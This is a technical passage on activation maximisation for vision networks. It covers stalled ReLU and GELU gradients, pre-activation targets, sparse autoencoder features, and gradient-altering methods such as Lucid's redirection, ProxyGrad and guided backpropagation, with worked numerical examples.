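The gradient of a channel target is the sum of the gradients at the channel's positions, so one active position is enough to start the optimisation. In the fifth layer of the network that Yosinski and colleagues studied, each channel has 169 positions. If each position had a 2 per cent chance of being active on a random starting image, independently of the others, optimisation of a single position would stall in 98 per cent of runs. Optimisation of the whole channel would stall only when all 169 positions were inactive, which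 would happen in about 3 per cent of runs.

This estimate is too favourable because it assumes that positions are independent. Neighbouring positions receive input from overlapping regions of the image, so they tend to be active or inactive together. On a nearly uniform grey image, all positions away from the edges receive almost the same input, so a channel target may stall nearly as often as a single unit. Stronger noise makes the regions differ more and restores some of the channel's advantage.

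### Maximising the pre-activation

The usual remedy is to maximise the pre-activation z, as in the first example. In Lucid, the user selects the pre-activation by name. For example, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476" stands for channel 476 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4a, before the ReLU. The library's introductory tutorial uses targets of this form throughout. Another Lucid notebook maximises the pre-ReLU response of the unit that responds to several kinds of ball, but measures the diversity between images after the ReLU.

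For a single unit, maximising the pre-activation instead of the output does not change which image is best. The ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so an image with the highest pre-activation also has the highest output. For a channel, the best image can change. Suppose a channel has two positions, with pre-activations of 6 and −4 on image A and of 2 and 1 on image B. The outputs after the ReLU sum to 6 for A and 3 for B, so A is better. The pre-activations sum to 2 for A and 3 for B, so B is better. The pre-activation sum includes negative values that the rest of the network never receives, so it favours images in which no position has a strongly negative value. An optimiser could avoid this by maximising the pre-activation until the channel is active, and then the output.

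The same applies to a sum of several channels. Lucid's tutorial optimises channel 465 alone, channel 476 alone, and their sum, reaching scores of about 1,785, 1,151 and 2,312 after 512 steps. The score for the sum is well above what either channel reached alone, which suggests that the final image activates both, although a high total could in principle include a negative value for one channel. It is also below 2,936, the total of the two separate scores, so the image is probably a compromise between the two patterns.

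A pre-activation target bypasses only the last ReLU, and the gradient still has to pass through those in earlier layers. Let the first layer have two units with outputs h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5), and let the target be the pre-activation of a second-layer unit,

z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2.

On the starting image (0.1, 0.2), the first-layer pre-activations are −0.4 and −0.3, so both outputs and both slopes are zero. The gradient of z with respect to the image is therefore (0, 0), and ascent on z stalls just as ascent on the output would.

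The gradient is unlikely to be blocked completely in a wide layer. If a unit depends on 100 units in the layer below, and each is independently inactive with a probability of 90 per cent, the probability that all 100 are inactive is less than 3 in 100,000. Partial blockage is much more common, because each inactive unit blocks its own share of the gradient. The optimiser then starts with whichever filters the starting image activates.

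Blank images are a less favourable case because the units in the first layers are not independent there. Many first-layer filters detect edges, and their weights sum to roughly zero. A filter with weights (1, −1) and a constant of −0.1 has a pre-activation of −0.1 on every uniform image. If all first-layer filters were of this type, no gradient could reach a uniform grey image from any target. Weak noise would not change this. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel, the difference between two pixels has a standard deviation of 0.014, and the filter needs a difference above 0.1, about seven standard deviations, to become active. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, it would be active at about a quarter of all positions. Real networks also contain colour detectors and filters with positive constants, so some gradient usually gets through.

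### Minimising a unit

Researchers sometimes look for the image that a unit responds to least. The output of a ReLU is a poor target for this, because its lowest value is zero and a vast range of images reach it. For example, the unit with pre-activation z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 has z = 0.4 at (0.8, 0.2). A single descent step of size 0.25 leads to (0.3, 0.45), where z = −0.85. The output and its gradient are now zero, so the optimiser stops. In his 2018 seminar slides *Feature Visualization*, Johannes Vogt recommends minimising the pre-activation instead, because its gradient does not vanish.

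The results can differ greatly from the preferred image. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the example of unit 484 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4d. Maximising its pre-activation produces wheels, and minimising it produces something that appears to have eyes. One could take this to mean that the unit distinguishes vehicles from animals.

The rest of the network never receives a unit's negative value, because the ReLU turns both −0.1 and −100 into zero. If the unit detects wheels, the next layer gets the same number from an image full of eyes as from an image that is only slightly unlike a wheel. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) raises this problem and examines what the most inhibiting images can mean for the network. In early layers, these images are related to the ones that excite the unit, but in later layers they look arbitrary.

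For a first-layer filter w, the image of a given norm with the lowest pre-activation is −w scaled to that norm, which is the preferred pattern with light and dark exchanged. In later layers, training may have done little to shape the negative values. When z is negative on a training image, the ReLU's zero slope also blocks the gradient for the unit's own weights, so an error on that image cannot change them, whether z is −0.1 or −100. The pattern that makes z as low as possible may therefore be a by-product of weights that training adjusted on other images.

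Inhibition still has an effect when an image also contains something that excites the unit. Suppose that the wheels in a photograph contribute 5 to z and the eyes contribute −4. The output is 1, and covering the eyes would raise it to 5. If the photograph contained only the eyes, z would be −4 and the output would be 0 whether or not the eyes were covered. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* therefore proposes studying inhibition in images that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. For unit 484, one could add eyes to pictures of wheels and measure whether the output falls. If it did, the minimised image would contain a pattern that affects the network's behaviour.

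### Smooth activation functions

Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, use an activation function called GELU in place of the ReLU. It is defined as

GELU(z) = zΦ(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU is close to z for large positive values and close to 0 for large negative ones. Between them it dips below zero, reaching a minimum of about −0.17 at z ≈ −0.75. Its slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the normal density. To the left of the minimum the slope is negative, so the output rises as z falls.

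An inactive ReLU unit leaves the image unchanged, but a GELU unit can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose the unit with z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 uses a GELU. At the starting point (0.1, 0.2), z = −1 and the GELU's slope is about −0.083. One step of gradient ascent on the output with η = 0.25 moves the image to about (0.06, 0.22). This raises the output from −0.159 to −0.149 but lowers z from −1 to −1.10. Further steps keep lowering z. The slope is still −0.085 at z = −2 but only −0.0005 at z = −4, so the image eventually almost stops changing, with the output just below zero.

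The optimiser activates the unit if z starts above −0.75, but makes z more negative if it starts below. This failure is harder to notice than a stalled ReLU because the gradient is not zero, the image changes and the score improves a little. Checking the sign of z after the run would reveal it. SiLU, another smooth function, has the same defect, with its minimum at about −1.28. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01, always has a slope in the right direction. With a slope of 0.01, though, the example would need 80 steps to bring z from −1 to 0, while ascent on z itself would need one.

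Maximising the pre-activation removes all of these differences at the target itself. Some targets need no special measure. Zhu and Cangelosi targeted coordinates of the vectors passed between layers in a vision transformer. These vectors are running sums to which each layer adds its result, and no activation function acts on them directly. A negative coordinate therefore has an ordinary gradient, although the GELUs inside earlier layers still affect how that gradient reaches the image.

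### Class probabilities

A softmax can also weaken the gradient, though it does not reduce it to exactly zero. The gradient of a class probability is

∇P_c = P_c(∇S_c − Σₖ P_k∇S_k),

where S_k is the logit of class k and the sum includes c itself. If only the logit S_c changes, the probability changes at the rate P_c(1 − P_c). This factor is 0.25 when P_c is 0.5 and approaches zero at both ends. With 1,000 equally probable classes, as one might have on a random starting image, P_c is 0.001 and the factor is about 0.001. The same step size therefore changes the image roughly a thousand times less than it would with the logit as the target.

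The logarithm of the probability has the same maxima without this weakness:

log P_c = S_c − log Σₖ exp(S_k).

The last term is the LogSumExp of the logits. The gradient of log P_c is the bracketed expression above without the factor P_c. It points in the same direction as ∇P_c, and is 1,000 times larger when P_c is 0.001.

Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization*, found this reformulation no better than the raw probabilities, so the small factor P_c is unlikely to be the main reason why probabilities give poorer images than logits. With plain gradient ascent, this factor could still slow a run considerably. An optimiser such as Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, would largely compensate for it.

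Olah and colleagues make an exception for very strong regularisation with a generative model, where the problem with probabilities goes away and they can be a principled target.

### The redirected ReLU gradient

A pre-activation target cannot help when the blockage is in an earlier layer, and in some software it is awkward to read a value from before the ReLU. Lucid includes another remedy, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged but alters how the gradient passes backwards through each ReLU. Visual, a library for the PyTorch framework, reimplements it. Both follow the usual convention of minimising a loss, here the negative of the target. A negative loss gradient at a unit therefore means that a higher value would help, and a positive one that a lower value would help. For each ReLU layer, the procedure is as follows:

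1. In the forward direction, compute max(0, z) as usual.
2. In the backward direction, take the incoming loss gradient and set it to zero wherever z is negative. This is the ordinary gradient.
3. For each image separately, check whether the ordinary gradient is zero across the entire layer. If it is not, pass it on unchanged.
4. If it is zero, go back to the incoming gradient. Set it to zero only where z is negative and the loss gradient is positive, and pass on the rest.
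5. After the first 16 optimisation steps, always pass on the ordinary gradient.

The exception in step 4 applies to inactive units whose pre-activation the optimiser would otherwise lower. Their output is already zero and cannot fall, so a lower pre-activation would only make them harder to activate later.

In the two-layer example above, the loss is −z = −h₁ + h₂ + 0.2, so the loss gradients reaching the two first-layer units are −1 and +1. Both units are inactive, so the ordinary gradient is (0, 0) and step 4 applies. It passes the −1, because descent would raise the first unit's pre-activation, and blocks the +1, because descent would lower the second unit's. The image receives the gradient (−1, 0), and a descent step with step size 0.25 raises x₁ by 0.25 and leaves x₂ at 0.2.

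| Steps taken | x₁ | Pre-activation of the first unit | Target z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The first step does not improve the target, since h₁ is still zero. The ordinary gradient could not have produced this step, because the response is flat there. After the second step the first unit is active, so the ordinary gradient is no longer zero and the procedure returns to it automatically. After the third step the target unit is also active.

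After the limit of 16 steps, the run follows the real gradient of the network, whereas some other methods keep a changed gradient for the whole run. The limit also means that the remedy can fail if the step size is too small. For the unit with z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, which starts at z = −1, a step size of 0.25 raises z by 1.25 per step, so one step activates the unit. A step size of 0.01 raises z by only 0.05 per step. After 16 steps z has risen to −0.2, the unit is still inactive, and the optimisation stalls again.

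The check in step 3 covers the entire layer, so a single active unit can switch the redirection off. Suppose the first layer of the example had a third unit that was active at the start and had a weight of 0.001 in z. The ordinary gradient would be tiny but not zero, so the procedure would pass it on, and the first unit, which has a weight of 1, would receive no gradient. In a wide network, some unit in each early layer is usually active, so the redirection probably acts mostly at the target's own layer. Only the target receives a loss gradient there, so the ordinary gradient is zero whenever the target is inactive. The check runs separately for each image in a batch, so if four images start from different noise and only one activates the target, the other three still get the redirected gradient.

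The advantage of redirection over a pre-activation target is that the objective is still the real output, so a channel target does not count negative values at inactive positions. However, redirection is useless for minimising a unit, because the loss gradient at the unit is then positive and the exception in step 4 blocks it as soon as the pre-activation falls below zero.

Visual has a second version of the rule for ReLU6, a ReLU that also caps its output at 6. The slope of ReLU6 is zero below 0 and above 6, so a unit can stall at either end. Above 6, the second version lets through gradients that would lower the pre-activation but blocks those that would raise it. Maximising the unit's output stops once it reaches 6, whereas maximising its pre-activation would continue.

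Anyone who uses Visual should check that the replacement has taken effect. According to the documentation, it does not apply to ReLUs written as function calls. The code also replaces only ReLU modules that are direct components of the model it receives, so a ReLU nested inside a larger block keeps its ordinary gradient. In a network built from such blocks, redirection may have no effect.

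## Features of sparse autoencoders

Many units in a trained network respond to several unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 unit whose images showed cats, foxes and cars. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a layer represents more concepts than it has units, so each unit helps represent several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second model meant to separate these concepts. It expresses the layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers call each entry a feature.

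Let a be the list of activations at one position of the layer. The encoder computes a pre-activation for each feature i,

z_i = w_i·(a − b) + c_i,

and an activation function turns it into the feature's value f_i. The decoder rebuilds the activations as b + Σ f_i d_i, where d_i is the feature's direction in the layer. Training makes the rebuilt activations match a, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most of the values f_i at or near zero.

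The sparsity of autoencoder features makes them difficult targets for activation maximisation. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, allowed 32 non-zero features at each position and used 16 times as many features as the layer has channels. A layer with 512 channels would then have 8,192 features, each active at 0.4 per cent of positions on average. The encoder selects 32 features at each position for any input, including noise. But most positions in a nearly uniform grey image have almost the same activations, so the encoder selects almost the same features at each of them. Nearly all the other features output zero across the whole image and give no gradient.

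Some features are also dead. Bozoukov cites a dictionary of 34 million features for a language model, of which only 12 million were alive.

In a vision transformer, the activations of each patch mix information from the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the patch of a photograph where a feature is most active is often not what causes the activation. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose. An optimisation that starts from a photograph should therefore use the whole picture, since a crop around the active patch may leave the feature inactive.

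### Three encoders and their gradients

Sparse encoders differ mainly in the activation function:

- **ReLU:** f_i = z_i if z_i > 0, and 0 otherwise.
- **TopK:** f_i = z_i if z_i is among the k largest pre-activations at that position, and 0 otherwise.
- **JumpReLU:** f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise, where θ_i is a positive threshold learned in training.

For all three functions, the gradient of f_i is ∇z_i when the feature is active and zero otherwise, so an inactive feature stalls the optimiser just as an inactive ReLU unit does. But with TopK or JumpReLU, a feature can be inactive even when its pre-activation is positive.

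A JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.0 and a pre-activation of 0.8 has an output of 0 and a gradient of 0. Raising the pre-activation to 0.95 changes neither. At 1.05 the output is 1.05, and above the threshold the feature's gradient is the same as that of the pre-activation.

Suppose a TopK autoencoder has k = 2, and features A, B and C have pre-activations of 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0. Their outputs are 3.0, 2.5 and 0. Raising C's pre-activation to 1.9 leaves its output at 0, because B's is still higher. C becomes active only above 2.5, and B's output then drops to 0. C's threshold therefore depends on the other features and changes with the image.

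Lucid's redirected gradient does not solve this problem. It changes only how gradients pass through ReLUs, and it has no effect at a unit whose pre-activation is already positive.

### Why a gradient is not enough

Maximising a feature's pre-activation z_i instead of its output f_i restores the gradient at the feature but does not guarantee that the feature becomes active. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1.0, a run may reach a local optimum at z_i = 0.95, or a regulariser may hold z_i there. The image then shows a clear pattern and the score has risen throughout the run, but f_i is still zero.

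In some cases no image can activate the feature. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common preparation step for vision transformers, which subtracts the mean from the activations and scales them to norm 1 before they enter the autoencoder. If b is zero, z_i can then never exceed ‖w_i‖ + c_i. For a feature with ‖w_i‖ = 1.2 and c_i = −0.4, the limit is 0.8, so no image can reach a threshold of 1.0. The optimiser must also prepare activations as in training. Otherwise, activations with a norm of 40 would make w_i·a about 40 times too large, and features could appear active when they are not.

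With TopK, the competing features may rise faster than the target. Suppose the optimiser could move the activations a directly along C's encoder vector, which has norm 1. Suppose also that the encoder vectors of A and B each have norm 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with C's. Moving a by 0.9 raises C by 0.9, from 1.0 to 1.9, but raises A and B by 0.9 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.44, to 4.44 and 3.94. C is now 2.04 behind B instead of 1.5, and further steps widen the gap.

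One could instead maximise the difference between C's pre-activation and the k-th largest one. In the example, this would favour changes that raise C more than B. The optimiser could also increase the difference by lowering B, much as it can raise a class probability by lowering the other classes' logits. The resulting image would show what distinguishes C from competing features, which need not be what activates C most strongly. With any of these objectives, running the finished image through the complete encoder shows whether the feature is active.

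### SALVE: a linear encoder

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) avoids the problem because its encoder is a single linear layer with no activation function. Features can therefore be negative, and f_i equals z_i, so there is no choice between maximising the value before and after the activation function. A penalty on the features' absolute values pushes them towards zero during training, but the encoder has no flat regions.

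Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, on ten classes of photographs, then trained the autoencoder on the 512 numbers that enter the classifier's final layer. The visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts pixels, penalising large pixel values and total variation. It also randomly shifts, scales and rotates the image at each step. In the one example, a feature for golf balls, circular shapes emerge from the noise and the final image has the dimpled texture of a golf ball. The example shows that the procedure can work, but Flovik gives no activation value or success rate for it.

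Signed features also complicate the choice between maximising and minimising. Flovik identifies the main feature of a class by the absolute value of its average on that class. If a feature averaged −4 on churches and close to 0 on everything else, maximising it would lead away from churches, so one would have to minimise it instead.

Flovik's encoder is simpler than those most researchers now use, and he recommends trying TopK and JumpReLU on larger problems. Starting from noise worked with his linear encoder, but that is no evidence that it works with TopK or JumpReLU.

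### TopK features in four vision models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one dictionary of 6,144 features for three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard classifier. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the list of features. During training, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces the feature values, and every decoder is trained to reconstruct its own model's activations from them. Each feature should therefore mean the same thing in all three models.

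To compare the models, Thasarathan and colleagues optimise a separate image for each one, targeting the same feature. They use TopK encoders, and the objective in their formula is the encoder's output after TopK. Following MACO, they fix the strength of each spatial wave in the image and adjust only its position. They do not report the starting image or the value of k. If their code follows the formula, a starting image that leaves the feature inactive at every patch would give no gradient. They did obtain images, which suggests that the feature was active at one or more patches early on, or that the code uses the pre-activation.

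The results are images without scores. Images for curves, crosses, round objects and keypads were recognisable in all three models, and simple patterns were larger in DINOv2's images than in the other two models' images. For a feature that responded to brown grass in photographs, some models' images also contained birds, so the feature may respond partly to animals.

More than 1,000 of the features are active about equally often in all three models, but others are active almost only in one. Some features for converging perspective lines are specific to DINOv2. Maximising the pre-activation of such a feature in SigLIP would still produce an image, and a viewer could mistake it for SigLIP's version of the concept even if the feature is never active in SigLIP. Checking whether the finished image activates the feature is therefore especially important in such comparisons.

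Bozoukov visualised features of TopK sparse autoencoders in five layers of InceptionV1 with Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid. He does not report the starting image or whether he maximised each feature's value before or after TopK. He found the images "very abstract" and hard to interpret on their own, but more often than not consistent with photographs that activate the same feature. He does not report how many were consistent, and seeing the photographs may make it easier to recognise their content in an abstract image.

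### EnergyDPS: from one image to a distribution

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to activation maximisation itself. With a regulariser R, the method finds the peak of a probability density proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)). In many dimensions, the peak can look unlike typical samples from the distribution. For example, if 154,587 pixel values are independent standard normal variables, the most probable image is all zeros, but nearly every random draw has a norm close to √154,587, or about 393. Similarly, an image at the peak may activate a feature strongly without resembling the images that usually activate it.

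Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a distribution q of images. Among all distributions in which a feature's average score s is at least some level m, they choose the one closest to the distribution p of natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where β grows with m.

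One sparse autoencoder feature responds weakly to green courts with line markings and strongly to tennis balls. Suppose that 90 per cent of natural images show neither and score 0, 9 per cent show a court and score 1, and 1 per cent show a ball and score 2. With β = 1.5, the shares in q are 60, 27 and 13 per cent. Activation maximisation would show only balls, but samples from q would also include courts.

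To draw such samples, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. Their method, EnergyDPS, works as follows:

1. Start from Gaussian noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image behind the current noisy one, and take an ordinary denoising step.
3. Compute the feature's score on the estimated clean image, and its gradient with respect to the noisy image.
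4. Add this gradient, multiplied by β and a step size, unless the score is already above a chosen cap.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

Sampling exactly from q would require a correction at every noise level, and this correction can't be computed in general. The proof that accompanies EnergyDPS covers this exact procedure, while the gradient in step 3 only approximates the correction.

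The experiments use a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. The encoder is a convolution followed by TopK with k = 64, applied at each of 16 × 16 positions. If A is the map of a feature's values at these positions, the score is

s = 0.3 max(A) + 0.7 mean(max(0, A)).

A value of 16 at a single position gives a score of 4.8, while a value of 16 at every position gives a score of 16, so images that contain the pattern in many places score higher.

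Zhou and colleagues do not make clear whether A contains values from before or after TopK. If the values are from before TopK, max(A) supplies a gradient even when the feature is inactive. If they are from after it, the gradient is zero until the feature becomes active somewhere. Gradient ascent on pixels would then stall, but the diffusion model continues to change the image and may activate the feature by chance. If it never does, the result is an ordinary sample unrelated to the feature. For one feature, the average score over 2,000 unguided samples was 0.0012. If every sample that activated the feature had scored 1, only about one in 800 would have activated it.

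### Results on DINOv3

The main comparison covers 100 randomly chosen features with high activations and includes MACO and DiffExplainer, which optimises the text prompt of a diffusion model. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The last column gives four people's average rating of how clearly four images for a feature share a concept.

| Method | Feature score | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating (1–4) |
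|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 |

Zhou and colleagues tuned each method to match the scores of the feature's four strongest photographs, so the similar feature scores show only that the tuning worked. The tuning also meant that the methods were compared at high activations, where the argument for showing weaker responses matters least. The human averages above come from the individual ratings, whereas those in the main text (1.92, 1.95 and 2.92) match the averages of the first three raters alone. EnergyDPS has the highest average either way, but the raters differed widely. One gave it 2.90 against 2.77 for MACO, and another gave it 3.57 against 1.02.

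The MACO runs started from random images and still reached high scores, so a random start does not always prevent activation. This may not hold for rarer features, because the sample contained only features with high activations. Zhou and colleagues describe their MACO as optimising pixels directly, unlike the version Thasarathan and colleagues used, so the comparison may not be fair to the original method.

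Image quality is a weak test of an explanation, since a diffusion model trained on photographs will produce photograph-like images for almost any target. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 for the same features, so part of what a viewer sees comes from the diffusion model. In a stronger test, people would predict which new photographs activate the feature, as they did for units in the *Feature Accentuation* experiment.

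## Changing the ReLU gradient throughout the optimisation

Even when the target is active from the start, ReLUs in earlier layers block part of its gradient at every step. Lucid's redirected gradient does little about this because it lasts at most 16 steps. In *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) change the ReLU's gradient for the whole run. They suspect that activation maximisation misses the best image more often in modern networks than in the small sigmoid networks of Erhan and colleagues.

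### Test functions with a known best image

Nobody knows the highest response a unit in a large trained network can reach, so it is hard to tell how far a result falls short. Linse, Barth and Martinetz therefore wrote small functions that a completely white image maximises, with pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Each function isolates one way gradient ascent can fail.

The simplest function is the sum of max(0, x) over all pixels x. A pixel that starts below zero has zero gradient and never changes. If the starting values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about half the pixels turn white and the other half keep their starting values. The average response per pixel rises from 0.25 to 0.5, whereas an all-white image would give 1. Linse and colleagues call this problem "sparse gradients". It is the same problem as the stalled ReLU, except that it affects only some of the pixels, so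 the image still changes and the response still rises.

A leaky ReLU, LReLU(z), multiplies negative values by a small number s, the negative slope, so its gradient there is s instead of zero. With the sum of LReLU(x) as the target, every pixel eventually turns white, but dark pixels brighten more slowly. For example, with s = 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, a pixel that starts at 0.5 reaches 1 in 10 steps. A pixel that starts at −0.5 needs 100 steps to reach zero and another 20 to reach 1. If the run stops after 50 steps, the image still shows which pixels were dark at the start. The delay can multiply in a deep network, since a gradient that passes through three inactive leaky ReLUs shrinks to a thousandth of its size. Patterns that the starting image favours can then develop long before the others.

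Local maxima are a more serious problem, because extra steps do not help. Take a single pixel and the function

f(x) = LReLU(x) + LReLU(−0.2x), with s = 0.1.

The function is f(1) = 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 for a white pixel, f(−1) = −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 for a black one, and 0 at x = 0. Its slope is 0.98 for positive x and −0.1 for negative x, so any pixel that starts below zero moves to black and stays there. Starting from evenly spread noise, about half the pixels turn black and the average response is 0.54.

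Linse and colleagues found similar behaviour with a single 3-by-3 filter. At each position, the filter adds the pixel on the left, subtracts p times the pixel on the right, and adds p times the pixel at the lower right. The target is the sum of the filter's outputs after a leaky ReLU. A white image maximises this target, apart from effects at the border. Each pixel contributes to three outputs, so its derivative depends on the ReLU's slope at each of them, which is 1 for positive outputs and 0.1 for negative ones in this example. If p = 0.2 and all three outputs are positive, the derivative is 1 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1 and the pixel brightens. If only the output that weights the pixel by −0.2 is positive, the derivative is 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.02 = −0.08 and the pixel darkens. Gradient ascent produced patterns that varied greatly with the starting image and did not resemble a white image.

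Linse and colleagues conclude that these failures cast doubt on the practical value of activation maximisation. The functions prove that gradient ascent can miss the best image by a wide margin, even in a one-layer network. But Linse and colleagues chose the weights to produce the failures, so the examples don't show how often trained networks fail this way. The examples also suggest one reason why results depend on the starting image, and Linse and colleagues think this dependence could explain why starting from averaged photographs works.

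### ProxyGrad

A larger negative slope s reduces all of these problems. In the single-pixel function, the function's slope for negative x is s − 0.2, so the local maximum at the black end disappears once s exceeds 0.2. At s = 1 the function is 0.8x. A network of only convolutions and leaky ReLUs becomes linear at s = 1, and gradient ascent finds the best image from any start. However, changing the slope in a trained network also changes its outputs, so the image would be optimised for a different network.

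ProxyGrad, the method that Linse and colleagues propose, changes the slope only in the backward direction. Going forward, each unit computes max(0, z) as usual. Going backward, it receives a gradient g from the layer above and passes on

g if z ≥ 0, and sg if z < 0.

The values of z come from the original network. In effect, the optimiser evaluates the image with the original network but takes its gradient from a second network with the same weights, the "proxy". The published code also passes on the full gradient when z is exactly zero, so optimisation does not stall on a blank image in a network without constant terms.

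The method also works with a leaky ReLU in the forward pass. If the single-pixel function keeps its slope of 0.1 in the forward pass and uses 0.3 in the backward pass, the altered gradient for negative x is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A pixel at −0.5 now moves towards white. The response first falls from 0.05 to 0, which would never happen in ordinary gradient ascent with small steps, and then rises to 0.98.

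The two-layer network from the discussion of inactive units shows how ProxyGrad differs from using leaky ReLUs in both the forward and backward passes. Its target is z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5). At the start, (0.1, 0.2), the ordinary gradient is zero, while ProxyGrad with s = 0.1 gives a gradient of (0.1, −0.1). Four steps of length 0.25 move the image to about (0.88, −0.36) and raise z from −0.2 to 0.18.

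The second pixel has become much darker, although h₂ was zero throughout and the darkening never affected the response. A viewer could easily mistake this for something that activates the unit. If the network itself used leaky ReLUs, h₂ would be −0.09 for the final image and would add 0.09 to the target. The optimiser would then be maximising a score that the original network does not produce.

In a deep network, leaky ReLUs also change the inputs of every later layer. For pre-activations with a standard normal distribution, Linse and colleagues calculate an average output of (1 − s)/√(2π), where s is the negative slope. This is 0.40 for a ReLU and 0.28 for a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.3. The next layer therefore receives inputs with a lower average than its weights were trained on.

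### Deconvnet and guided backpropagation

ProxyGrad was not the first method to alter the ReLU's gradient. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the deconvnet, which runs a network in reverse to show what caused an activation. They objected to activation maximisation because it needs a carefully chosen starting image and gives no information about a unit's invariances. Their method avoids the starting image by projecting from photographs:

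1. Run a photograph through the network, and record which position won in each max-pooling window.
2. Choose one activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. Going back through the layers, return each value to the winning position, replace negative values with zero, and apply the layer's filters in reverse.
4. Stop at the pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet to project the nine strongest activations of each channel on a set of validation photographs back to pixel space. In one case the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all emphasised the grass in the background. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that the calculation is the same as ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation sets the gradient to zero where the unit's pre-activation is negative, while a deconvnet sets the backward signal to zero where that signal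 is itself negative, whether or not the unit was active.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the two conditions by passing on a value only if both the pre-activation and the incoming gradient are positive. Its network had no max-pooling, so there were no positions of maxima to record.

The table compares the rules for four units. A positive gradient means a higher value would raise the target. ProxyGrad uses s = 0.1.

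| Pre-activation | Incoming gradient | Ordinary | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

Guided backpropagation makes an already sparse gradient sparser. A deconvnet discards every negative value but lets positive ones through, even at inactive units. ProxyGrad keeps every value and reduces only those at inactive units.

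Guided backpropagation and deconvnets usually produce much cleaner pictures than the ordinary gradient. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that these clean pictures contain little information about the target. When applied to the classifier VGG-16 with a photograph of a tabby cat, both methods gave almost the same picture regardless of which class score they started from. The ordinary gradient was noisy but changed greatly with the class.

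Nie and colleagues explain this with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and random weights. The filters that are active on a patch of the photograph point in roughly the same direction as the patch, so their average resembles it. In the ordinary gradient, some active filters have positive weights for the chosen class and others have negative ones, so the sum looks like noise. Guided backpropagation discards the filters with negative weights and adds up the rest, which recovers the patch. A different class keeps a different selection of active filters, but their average is much the same. With enough filters, the result is approximately the input image, even though the network is untrained. For filters covering three by three pixels in three colours, roughly a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

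A deconvnet gives only noise in this random network, because it also includes the inactive filters. If the network has max-pooling, the winning positions are mostly those of active filters, and the deconvnet also recovers the photograph, though less precisely.

These methods explain a photograph in a single backward pass, but their output could also be used as the update in activation maximisation. In the random network, guided backpropagation would add a copy of the current image at each step. Starting from noise, the optimiser would produce the same noise with higher contrast, whatever the target. The effect would probably be weaker in a trained network, but a cleaner gradient is not always more informative about the target.

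### Results on ResNet18

Linse and colleagues tested ProxyGrad on the class scores of ResNet18, using weights already trained on the ImageNet photographs. Each run started from Gaussian noise on a grey background, with 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. They divided the gradient by its norm before each step:

x ← R(x + 25 g/‖g‖),

where g is the gradient and R is the regulariser, either nothing or a weak blur and a small rotation. Each step thus has a length of 25 before regularisation. Spread over 150,528 pixel values, this is a typical change of about 0.064 per value.

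Dividing the gradient by its norm makes the comparison fairer. Without this step, at a fixed learning rate, ProxyGrad might have scored higher merely because it took longer steps. In a separate measurement on ResNet18 with random weights, ProxyGrad's gradients grew as the slope increased, whereas those of leaky networks shrank. Linse and colleagues traced the shrinking to batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values by their standard deviation.

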